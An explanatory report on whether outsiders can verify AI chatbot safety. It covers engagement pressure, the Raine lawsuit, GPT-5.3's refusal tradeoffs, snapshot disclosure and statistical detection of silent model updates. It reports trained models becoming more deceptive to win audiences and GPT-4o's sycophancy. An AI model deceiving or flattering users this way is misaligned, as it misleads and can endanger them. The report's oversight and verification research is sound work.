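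In the reported message, the head of ChatGPT linked the safer model to a problem with growth, but the message does not show that anyone weakened a safeguard to meet the target. OpenAI said another update in October made the model better at recognizing users in distress. When the company released GPT-5.2 in December, it reported better answers on suicide and self-harm and fewer mistaken refusals, according to Platformer.

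Usage is a poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for people. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be partly because people in difficulty use the chatbot more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. The researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the idea made no progress for months. A target for daily users counts people rather than hours, so a company can meet it without longer sessions, but a company that tracks only that number could easily miss the harm to its heaviest users.

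### An experiment on winning audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. Two small models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 real items for training and another 1,024 for evaluation.

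During training, a model wrote two messages about the same item. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different biographies, who commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. The simpler method fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. After training, GPT-4o checked the models' messages for faults, such as claims that contradicted the product description.

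The table shows some of the results for text feedback. The win rate is the share of contests the trained model won against its original version, so 50% means no improvement. Each row describes a single training run, whereas the paper's abstract pairs some gains in sales and votes with fault rates from other runs.

| Model and task | Win rate | Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
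| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The researchers measured five kinds of fault in each of the two models, and the rate rose in nine of the ten cases even though they had told the models to stay truthful. Some of the increases are tiny. Llama's misrepresentation rate in sales rose by 14% in relative terms, but only from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

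Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while winning hardly any more contests, so fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the faults. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen pitches would have been a useful comparison.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation again rose, by an average of 19% and 18% in relative terms. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect therefore depends on the audience.

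The researchers also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the trained version. People preferred the trained version's description in 56% of cases (520 of 925), so the gain in persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to real people. The harm might not carry over as well, because real customers can check claims and punish sellers who invent them, as El and Zou acknowledge.

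The experiment concerns advertisements and posts, so it can't show how much competition has changed any commercial chatbot. The GPT-4o update provides evidence from real users, who preferred the more sycophantic version in A/B tests, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for how strong that preference was.

### The Raine family's allegations

A lawsuit accuses OpenAI of loosening a safeguard on purpose to keep users engaged. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents sued in August and amended their complaint in October to allege that OpenAI twice weakened the rules for such conversations in its Model Spec and the guidelines that preceded it.

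Ostrovsky (2025) reports in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" but also "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the teen's family, calls these rules contradictory. He also says that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for a week instead of months because it wanted to beat Gemini.

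The second alleged change came on 12 February 2025, when OpenAI introduced a list of disallowed content that did not include self-harm. *News Alert* (2025), a summary that argues the family's case, says this downgraded the ban to an instruction to "take care in risky situations". But Ostrovsky notes that another part of the document still forbade the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm, so the February edit is weaker evidence of loosening than the summary suggests. The May 2024 edit clearly replaced refusal with continued conversation. Whether that was less safe depends on what the model said next, since a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to.

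A changed specification does not by itself show that the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI has to train a model to follow it, and training can fail or have other effects. The GPT-4o update was sycophantic even though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. To connect the edits to ChatGPT's answers, the family would need evidence such as training instructions from before and after each edit, or results from running the same test conversations on models from both periods.

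The family's lawyers also point to Adam's use of ChatGPT. According to *News Alert*, he had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, and 1.6% contained self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, and 17% did. The rise followed the February edit to the document, but a worsening crisis could have produced the same pattern without the edit. OpenAI also updated the model itself in late March.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In the court filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and noted that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The company also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*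 (2025), OpenAI said the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. Edelson replied that OpenAI had ignored the changes to the Model Spec, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

The allegations remain unproven. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California grouped the Raine case with similar ones (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). In August the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the cases (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

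### GPT-5.3 Instant and the case for refusing less

Some loosening of safeguards is justified. Refusing a harmless request denies a person help and may protect nobody. It can also lead people to switch to a product with weaker safeguards.

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI promoted an update to ChatGPT's most-used model partly by saying that it refused less. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that the new model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals" and gives fewer moralizing introductions. In one example, a user asks for help calculating trajectories for long-distance archery. The older GPT-5.2 Instant declines to help with hitting a real target but still gives the standard formula for a projectile's range. GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the arrow's weight and speed and starts calculating. The old refusal probably didn't make anyone safer, since archery is a sport and the formula is in physics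 textbooks.

The update looks worse in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which reports how often each model avoided producing disallowed content on a set of difficult conversations. In the last three rows, a simulated user kept the conversation going and OpenAI scored every reply.

| Test (higher is safer) | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
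| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.2% | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Graphic violence | 88.9% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Hate | 95.9% | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| Extremism | 100% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Biology | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mental health, long conversations | 83.2% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Emotional reliance, long conversations | 94.5% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
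| Self-harm, long conversations | 84.5% | 92.0% | 91.1% |

The model failed more often than GPT-5.2 Instant on sexual content (13.4%, up from 7.4%) and self-harm (10.5%, up from 7.7%). OpenAI acknowledges both regressions. It says that the drops in performance on violence have little statistical significance, and that the test conversations are deliberately hard and do not represent ordinary use. When OpenAI tried the model on real users, it saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

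OpenAI says the new model scores higher than GPT-5.1 Instant on average. The unweighted average of the eight single-response tests is 90.5% for the new model, 90.9% for GPT-5.1 Instant and 91.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI must have weighted the tests differently or included others, but it does not explain its method in the card.

The new model did much better on nonviolent illicit behaviour, where a general loosening would probably have lowered its score, and it also improved on emotional reliance. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that reducing refusals caused the drops. The card doesn't measure over-refusal, although reducing it was one of the update's main selling points, so readers can't compare what users gained with what they lost.

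OpenAI relies on additional safeguards in ChatGPT, outside the model itself, to handle sexual content. The GPT-5.3 card mentions these safeguards only for ChatGPT, so a business using the API shouldn't assume that it has them. The card for a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, also describes a measure to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. OpenAI adds further protections for people it believes may be under 18.

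According to the web edition of the card, the scores are for the version released on 26 February 2026. OpenAI also warns there that it is "continually iterating" on its models, so a later version could score differently.

### When loosening pays

Verification can reduce a company's incentive to loosen safeguards by raising the chance that it gets caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 5 from improperly loosening a safeguard and loses 20 if someone catches it. If the chance of detection is p, its expected profit is 5 − 20p, which is positive only if p is below 25%. At a 10% chance of detection the company expects to gain 3, and at 40% it expects to lose 3.

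Governments could also deter developers from loosening safeguards by imposing larger penalties. But if the chance of detection stayed at 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 50. With better verification, a smaller penalty would be enough.

Competition gives companies more reason to loosen their safeguards. Suppose a company that keeps its safeguards loses 3 because users move to a competitor that has loosened its own. If the company loosens too, it still gains 5, which leaves it 8 better off than if it had kept its safeguards. Loosening is then worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below 40%. The company might prefer that everyone kept their safeguards, yet drop its own because it suspects that others have dropped theirs. Credible evidence that competitors have kept their safeguards would remove this reason and bring the threshold back to 25%.

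False accusations weaken the deterrent. If a check wrongly accuses careful companies with probability q, at the same cost of 20, then keeping the safeguard has an expected cost of 20q. A company is then better off loosening the safeguard whenever p − q is below 25%. A check that catches 40% of offenders but also accuses 20% of careful companies would fail to deter, because the difference is only 20 points. A watchdog that treated every drop in refusals as an offence would do even worse, because it would punish improvements like the archery answer.

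The calculation applies to companies that know they are loosening a safeguard. OpenAI says it did not intend to make GPT-4o sycophantic. A penalty can't directly deter a mistake, though it can encourage more testing. Verification still helps by exposing mistakes sooner. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was obvious in ordinary conversation. They would be much less likely to notice a small increase in how often a model gives dangerous answers about self-harm.

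Being caught can hurt a developer in several ways. Users punished OpenAI for the April 2025 update, even though the A/B testers had liked it. Courts may impose larger penalties. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes how plaintiffs are applying traditional product liability to chatbots. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would spare it the stricter rules for products. A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate lawsuit over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

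Business customers and insurers could also reward safety before anyone is hurt. A hospital could refuse to renew a contract unless the developer reran agreed safety tests after each update, and an insurer could charge more if the developer changed its filters without notice. Both would need a way to tell when the model or its filters had changed.

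## Can outsiders tell which version is being served?

A hospital that wants to know whether its chatbot is still safe has to connect the version its staff use with the version the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection a chain of custody, a legal term for the documented history of a piece of evidence. They looked for a complete chain at nine developers and found none.

Outsiders can match a developer's safety evaluation to the model being served only if the evaluation names the exact snapshot tested, they can call that snapshot, and they can confirm that a response came from it. Suppose a system card reports that a model handled 98% of harmful requests safely, and a researcher who repeats the test gets 93%. If the card gives only a product name, the researcher can't tell whether the developer overstated its result or has changed the model since. If the developer has retired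 the snapshot, outsiders can't repeat the test. Even if the snapshot is still available, the researcher has to trust the developer that the same model, system prompt and filters are behind it. An API response usually includes the model's name, but the developer fills in that field.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall published their Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026. It covers nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which are services that run models, often from other companies, for customers. Twenty-nine questions apply to the developers, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and safety evaluations, and four others apply to the hosts.

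One rater answered the questions from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, a date and a quotation for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently. When every developer scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

| What the researchers looked for | Developers that have it |
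|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety results compared across versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to pin a snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A public list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog that flags safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
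| Disclosure of which snapshot the chatbot app uses | 0 of 7 |
| A verifiable link from an API response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

Most of these developers publish safety results, but they rarely say exactly which version the results describe. Anthropic is the exception, as it stated in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability scores in that card are the highest reached by any of several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the maximum is a cautious way to estimate danger, but those scores may not describe the model customers use.

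The researchers found no developer that offers a verifiable link, but they applied a strict standard. A customer who calls Claude Opus 4.7 can find the matching system card by name, which may be enough for someone who trusts Anthropic. The researchers wanted a mechanism that would also convince someone who doesn't.

OpenAI scored the most points, with 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The average was 16.4. Cohere was scored out of 35 because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it, and its 22 points gave it a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI. According to the paper's text, four developers document behaviour changes in existing models, but the tally beside it gives three.

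Because only one rater scored the companies, a difference of a point or two between them means little. The zeros are more reliable, since one document from any developer would refute them. A low score is not evidence of misconduct, because the scorecard measures disclosure, and a developer could keep careful internal records of every change without publishing them. Meta's score may also partly reflect limited access, because its API was available only as a preview or through a waiting list during part of the study.

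### Which GPT-5 did OpenAI test?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is one of the most detailed in the sample, with separate safety scores for many categories of harm. Most of these scores are for two models labeled `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. However, API customers can call a snapshot named `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that connects this snapshot to either label.

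A reader can make a good guess, because the card says the API gives direct access to the thinking model, and the snapshot's name contains the date OpenAI published the card. But developers run many of their tests before launch, so OpenAI may have tested an earlier snapshot instead.

It is harder to tell which version of ChatGPT's non-reasoning GPT-5 model is being served. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) says that GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a system of reasoning models, non-reasoning models and a router, whereas GPT-5 in the API is only the reasoning model. Even with its reasoning set to the minimum, the API model is different from the non-reasoning model in ChatGPT. OpenAI offered the non-reasoning model to developers as `gpt-5-chat-latest`, which is an alias rather than a dated snapshot. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot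 so that the model's behaviour would not change after researchers published results about it. The user did not mind OpenAI keeping the system prompt secret.

A fixed copy would have helped outsiders check OpenAI's promise to improve its models' handling of two kinds of harmful content. The card reports that `gpt-5-main` did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and on sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the failures in the second category to be of low severity. With the August model still available under its own identifier, an outsider could have given the same prompts to it and to a later version. An outsider who had only an alias would have needed to save the model's answers in August.

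Two other details in the card make comparisons difficult. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as which answers users prefer, so ChatGPT may send the same question to a different model a month later. When OpenAI compared its new models with older ones still in service, it tested the latest versions of the older models, so their scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. Readers therefore can't assume that a model name refers to the same version in two system cards.

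OpenAI could fix part of this with one line in each system card. Ted Sanders, a research manager at the company, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison that OpenAI never silently changes the models in its API, explicitly excepting `chatgpt-4o-latest`. If that is right, OpenAI's dated snapshots are stable, and each card only has to name the snapshot that OpenAI tested. The *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still introduced the model by a label, `gpt-5.4-thinking`.

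### The models behind `deepseek-chat`

DeepSeek's *Change Log* shows how quickly a test result can go out of date when a developer points the same model name to a new version. A researcher who tested `deepseek-chat` on 9 December 2024 was testing DeepSeek-V2.5. The name pointed to an upgrade, V2.5-1210, the next day and to a new generation, V3, on 26 December. By December 2025 it pointed to V3.2.

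DeepSeek published the date and version of each update, so anyone who kept the date of a test can work out which model they tested, though they can't necessarily call it again. The larger gap is in the safety evidence. In its log entries for these upgrades, DeepSeek reported gains in areas such as mathematics, coding and writing, but no safety results, and the scorecard found no quantitative safety results from DeepSeek anywhere. Even someone with a complete record of versions would therefore have had no published safety scores to match to them.

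In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias to V4-Flash and announced that it would discontinue the name in July. It has since redirected newer names too. `deepseek-v4-flash` led to a preview model in April, to a retrained one from 31 July and to V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture, from 10 September, although a customer might expect that name to refer to a fixed version. DeepSeek pointed the current name, `deepseek-flash`, to another update on 17 October.

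DeepSeek's app and API can also differ. The July update changed the API but not the app or website. In November, DeepSeek began offering API customers a safety filter like the one in its app. Customers have to switch it on, and DeepSeek advises those who serve the public to do so. Two businesses that call `deepseek-flash` may therefore give their users different levels of protection.

### One model at several hosts

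When DeepSeek upgraded `deepseek-v4-flash` in July, Tencent Cloud, which also hosts the model, postponed the change to validate the new version first. It told customers that the name would still point to the preview version. For a time, the same name referred to different models at the two companies. The delay was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that a safety test at one company would have revealed little about the model served by the other.

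Hosts can also run the same model with different safeguards. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models. In 2025, Anthropic's *All models* stated that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform, but this did not cover a host's own filters.

Hosted versions can also differ in numerical precision. Hosts may quantize a model to save money, and the rounding could make the model comply with a request it would otherwise only just refuse. Abraham and Bucknall report that Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4 and tells customers so. Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish this information, which shows that hosts can disclose it.

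Developers and cloud platforms also retire models on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another eleven months. A late retirement can help researchers retest an old version, but customers may also be using a model that its developer has stopped offering, possibly with different filters from the ones in the original tests.

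### What a content hash proves

Replicate, another host, has a stronger way to identify models. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, the company publishes a new version whenever a model's author retrains it, fixes a bug in its code or updates software it depends on. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, which customers can still use to call old versions.

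A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one bit produces a different one. With a secure hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. A company can point a name like `deepseek-chat` to a new model, but the new model's file would have a different hash. An evaluator who publishes the hash with their results therefore identifies exactly which file they tested.

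Replicate computes and reports the hash itself, so customers still have to trust that its servers run the version they requested. Abraham and Bucknall therefore go a little too far when they conclude that evaluators can use the hash to verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the one they tested. One possible remedy is attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about what it ran.

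The hash also covers only what is in the package. Datakami's *weights*, the documentation for a tool that prepares models for Replicate, lets authors either put the weights in the package or download them when the model starts. If the package downloads them, its hash pins the weights only if the package contains a hash of the weights and checks the download against it. The package's hash also excludes any filter that a host runs outside the package.

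Many of Replicate's customers don't use hashes. Replicate's *Official models* describes more than 100 models that the company keeps up to date and that customers can call without specifying a version, so the models' names work like aliases. Hashes also gave Replicate little advantage on the scorecard. It got three points out of four, the same as five other hosts, apparently because ordinary identifiers that never change also satisfy the relevant question.

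Developers that keep their weights secret could still use hashes. OpenAI, for example, could publish in each system card a single hash of the weights, system prompt and filter settings it had tested, without revealing any of them. An auditor with inside access could later hash the files in use and compare the result with the published hash. The public couldn't do this, but OpenAI could no longer change its account of which version it had tested.

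### Is disclosure getting better?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used after release and the effects of that use.

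Changes to the index explain part of the fall. The researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages don't measure quite the same thing. But most of the companies they had scored before also did worse. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost six or fewer. Sometimes the evaluation itself is missing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was significantly late with its documents for Gemini 2.5.

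*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* checks whether a developer discloses its rules for naming versions, a changelog and the numerical precision it uses in its main distribution channels. The first edition (2023) gave credit for version names if the developer guaranteed that a fixed version number would always refer to the same model, or if it marked a changeable version with a word such as "latest". A developer could meet that standard without naming the snapshot used in a safety evaluation, so a good score on version names doesn't show that the version being served is the one that was evaluated.

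Documents about a model may also leave out the product built on it. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on 30 leading AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel. Only four had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI, also found in a 2026 review that the public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are after release.

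### Terms of service and safe harbours

If a developer doesn't disclose which version it is serving, outsiders can test the system themselves, but the developer's terms of service may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking (running standard tests on a model and comparing the results). Cohere bans it outright, forbidding use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them.

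The count of six probably overstates the legal obstacle. A university researcher who measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests is not building a competing product. In the one case the researchers cite, Anthropic cut off Claude access in July 2025 for OpenAI, which is plainly a competitor, though press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Still, the developer interprets its own terms and can close an account without going to court, so a careful researcher might avoid the risk.

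In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers make two commitments to protect good-faith research. Under the legal commitment, a company promises not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its policy for reporting vulnerabilities. It treats their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and waives any conflicting terms of use for that work. Under the technical commitment, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts and reverses any penalties made by mistake. It also agrees not to limit research because it goes against the company's interests, and to offer a research access programme with independent review of proposals.

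Researchers who track updates need both commitments. A promise not to sue is of little help to someone who loses their account halfway through comparing two versions. The proposal's weak point is that the company writes the policy researchers must follow. If that policy covers only security flaws, a study of whether a chatbot has become worse at handling conversations about suicide might fall outside it.

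Wan and colleagues have since included the idea in the Transparency Index, which checks whether each developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to provide the protection, so that it would not depend on each company's goodwill, and to set rules on which changes a developer must disclose. Their safe harbour would cover benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. They suggest that testers might have to explain their methods, notify the developer within a fixed period and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude a hospital that tests a chatbot before renewing its contract, or an insurer deciding what to charge.

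## How can outsiders detect that a model has changed?

Outsiders who aren't told about an update can look for one by sending the model the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. Researchers call this change detection. Language models pick their words partly at random, so answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. Testers therefore have to judge whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

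### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In mid-2023 many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In one task they asked the models whether a number was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Its average response shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June snapshot skipped the reasoning and gave only an answer. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

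*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply published soon after the first version of the paper, disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had lost ability. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither snapshot could do the task, and only the guess had changed. They found a similar flaw in the coding test. The June snapshot had started adding explanations, and the test counted an answer as a failure if it contained anything besides runnable code.

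The figures above come from a revised version of the paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. The March snapshot still did well, probably because the new composites were easier. The critics had removed every number with a factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March snapshot therefore had some real skill with easy numbers. Comparing outputs can establish that a model's behaviour has changed, but not that it has lost an ability. The June snapshot scored lower, but a different prompt might have brought its reasoning back.

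OpenAI had labelled the two snapshots as different versions, so outsiders knew without testing that they differed. A change is harder to detect when the model's name stays the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a service still labelled `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, whose users want to know whether today's configuration is the one somebody evaluated last month.

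### Same model or different model?

Statisticians treat detecting a change as a hypothesis test. Let P be the probabilities of all possible answers to the test prompts on the first date, and Q the probabilities on a later date. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, meaning nothing has changed. The tester collects answers on both dates and rejects the null hypothesis if the two sets differ too much.

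The test can report a change when there was none (a false alarm) or miss a real one. The chance of catching a real change is the test's power. A more sensitive threshold raises the power but also causes more false alarms. Collecting more answers per check makes both errors less likely, but each answer costs money, and a monitor may run thousands of checks a year.

If a model's weights are public, testers can run their own copy and compare its outputs with those of a company's service. This shows whether the company is serving the model the developer published. If the weights are not public, testers can only compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones.

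Outsiders need statistics to detect a changed model even when the deliberate randomness in its answers is switched off. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the rounding in the calculation depends on what else is in the batch, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities from one minute to the next. A monitor that raised an alarm at every difference would raise false alarms almost constantly.

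### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that needs only the text of a model's answers. It works with any prompts, including ones that have no correct answer. In the main experiments, the model had to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages for 50 tokens each.

The test measures how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. This count is the kernel, written k. If y and y′ are two answers from the first sample and z and z′ are two from the second, all to the same prompt, the distance between the distributions is

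MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E means the average over all such pairs and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two old answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new answer agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be close to 12 and the distance close to zero.

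The tester can check whether a distance of 6 is larger than chance would produce by mixing all the answers together, dealing them at random into two groups and recalculating the distance. The tester repeats this a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance of at least 6. If the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%, the tester reports a change.

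With about ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written). It can also detect retraining on a subject unrelated to the prompts, so a tester doesn't have to guess which subject the developer chose. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code for 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

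In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one model served by one company. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models and nine companies, and 11 of them gave answers that didn't match Meta's published weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost at most a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this, and sceptics can repeat the audit using the public code.

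The test is less reliable for subtle changes, such as a milder reduction in numerical precision from 32 to 16 bits, where it had much less power. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports even lower power for quantized versions of smaller models, never reaching 20% and usually near 5%. Power of 5% is no better than raising alarms at random if the false-alarm rate is also 5%. The same paper found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, which makes it harder to decide how large a distance is suspicious.

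### Tracking token probabilities

A tester can learn more from each request if the API also returns token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

Because these numbers fluctuate, the method repeats the request and averages them. If ā is a token's average log probability in the first sample and b̄ its average in the second, the test statistic is

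S = (1/n) × (|ā₁ − b̄₁| + |ā₂ − b̄₂| + … + |āₙ − b̄ₙ|),

where n is the number of different tokens seen. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.40 and −2.10 one week and −0.52, −1.30 and −2.40 the next. The differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, so S is 0.14. Shuffling the two samples, as before, shows whether 0.14 is unusual for that endpoint.

To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. The alterations ranged from a single step of fine-tuning to the removal of most of the weights. The table's accuracy score is the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

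| Method | Accuracy | 95% interval | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so log probability tracking may not be much more accurate than the algebra questions, but it costs over two thousand times less. Model Equality Testing did worse here than in the paper that introduced it because many of the alterations were tiny.

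At that price, continuous monitoring is practical. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints at ten companies every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

Of the changes detected, 34 were on models with public weights. These models accounted for about four fifths of the endpoints, and each endpoint changed about once a year on average. Endpoints for the closed models served by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure changed about once every four years. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is consistent with a statement by Ted Sanders of OpenAI that the company doesn't silently alter the models in its API.

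The changes remain "suspected" because no company confirmed one. The hosts Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

The method depends on access that companies can withdraw. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, only 23% returned log probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter. This made one-token checks impossible there, although OpenAI's own API still allowed them.

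### Prompts on the border between two answers

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method that is nearly as sensitive but needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely.

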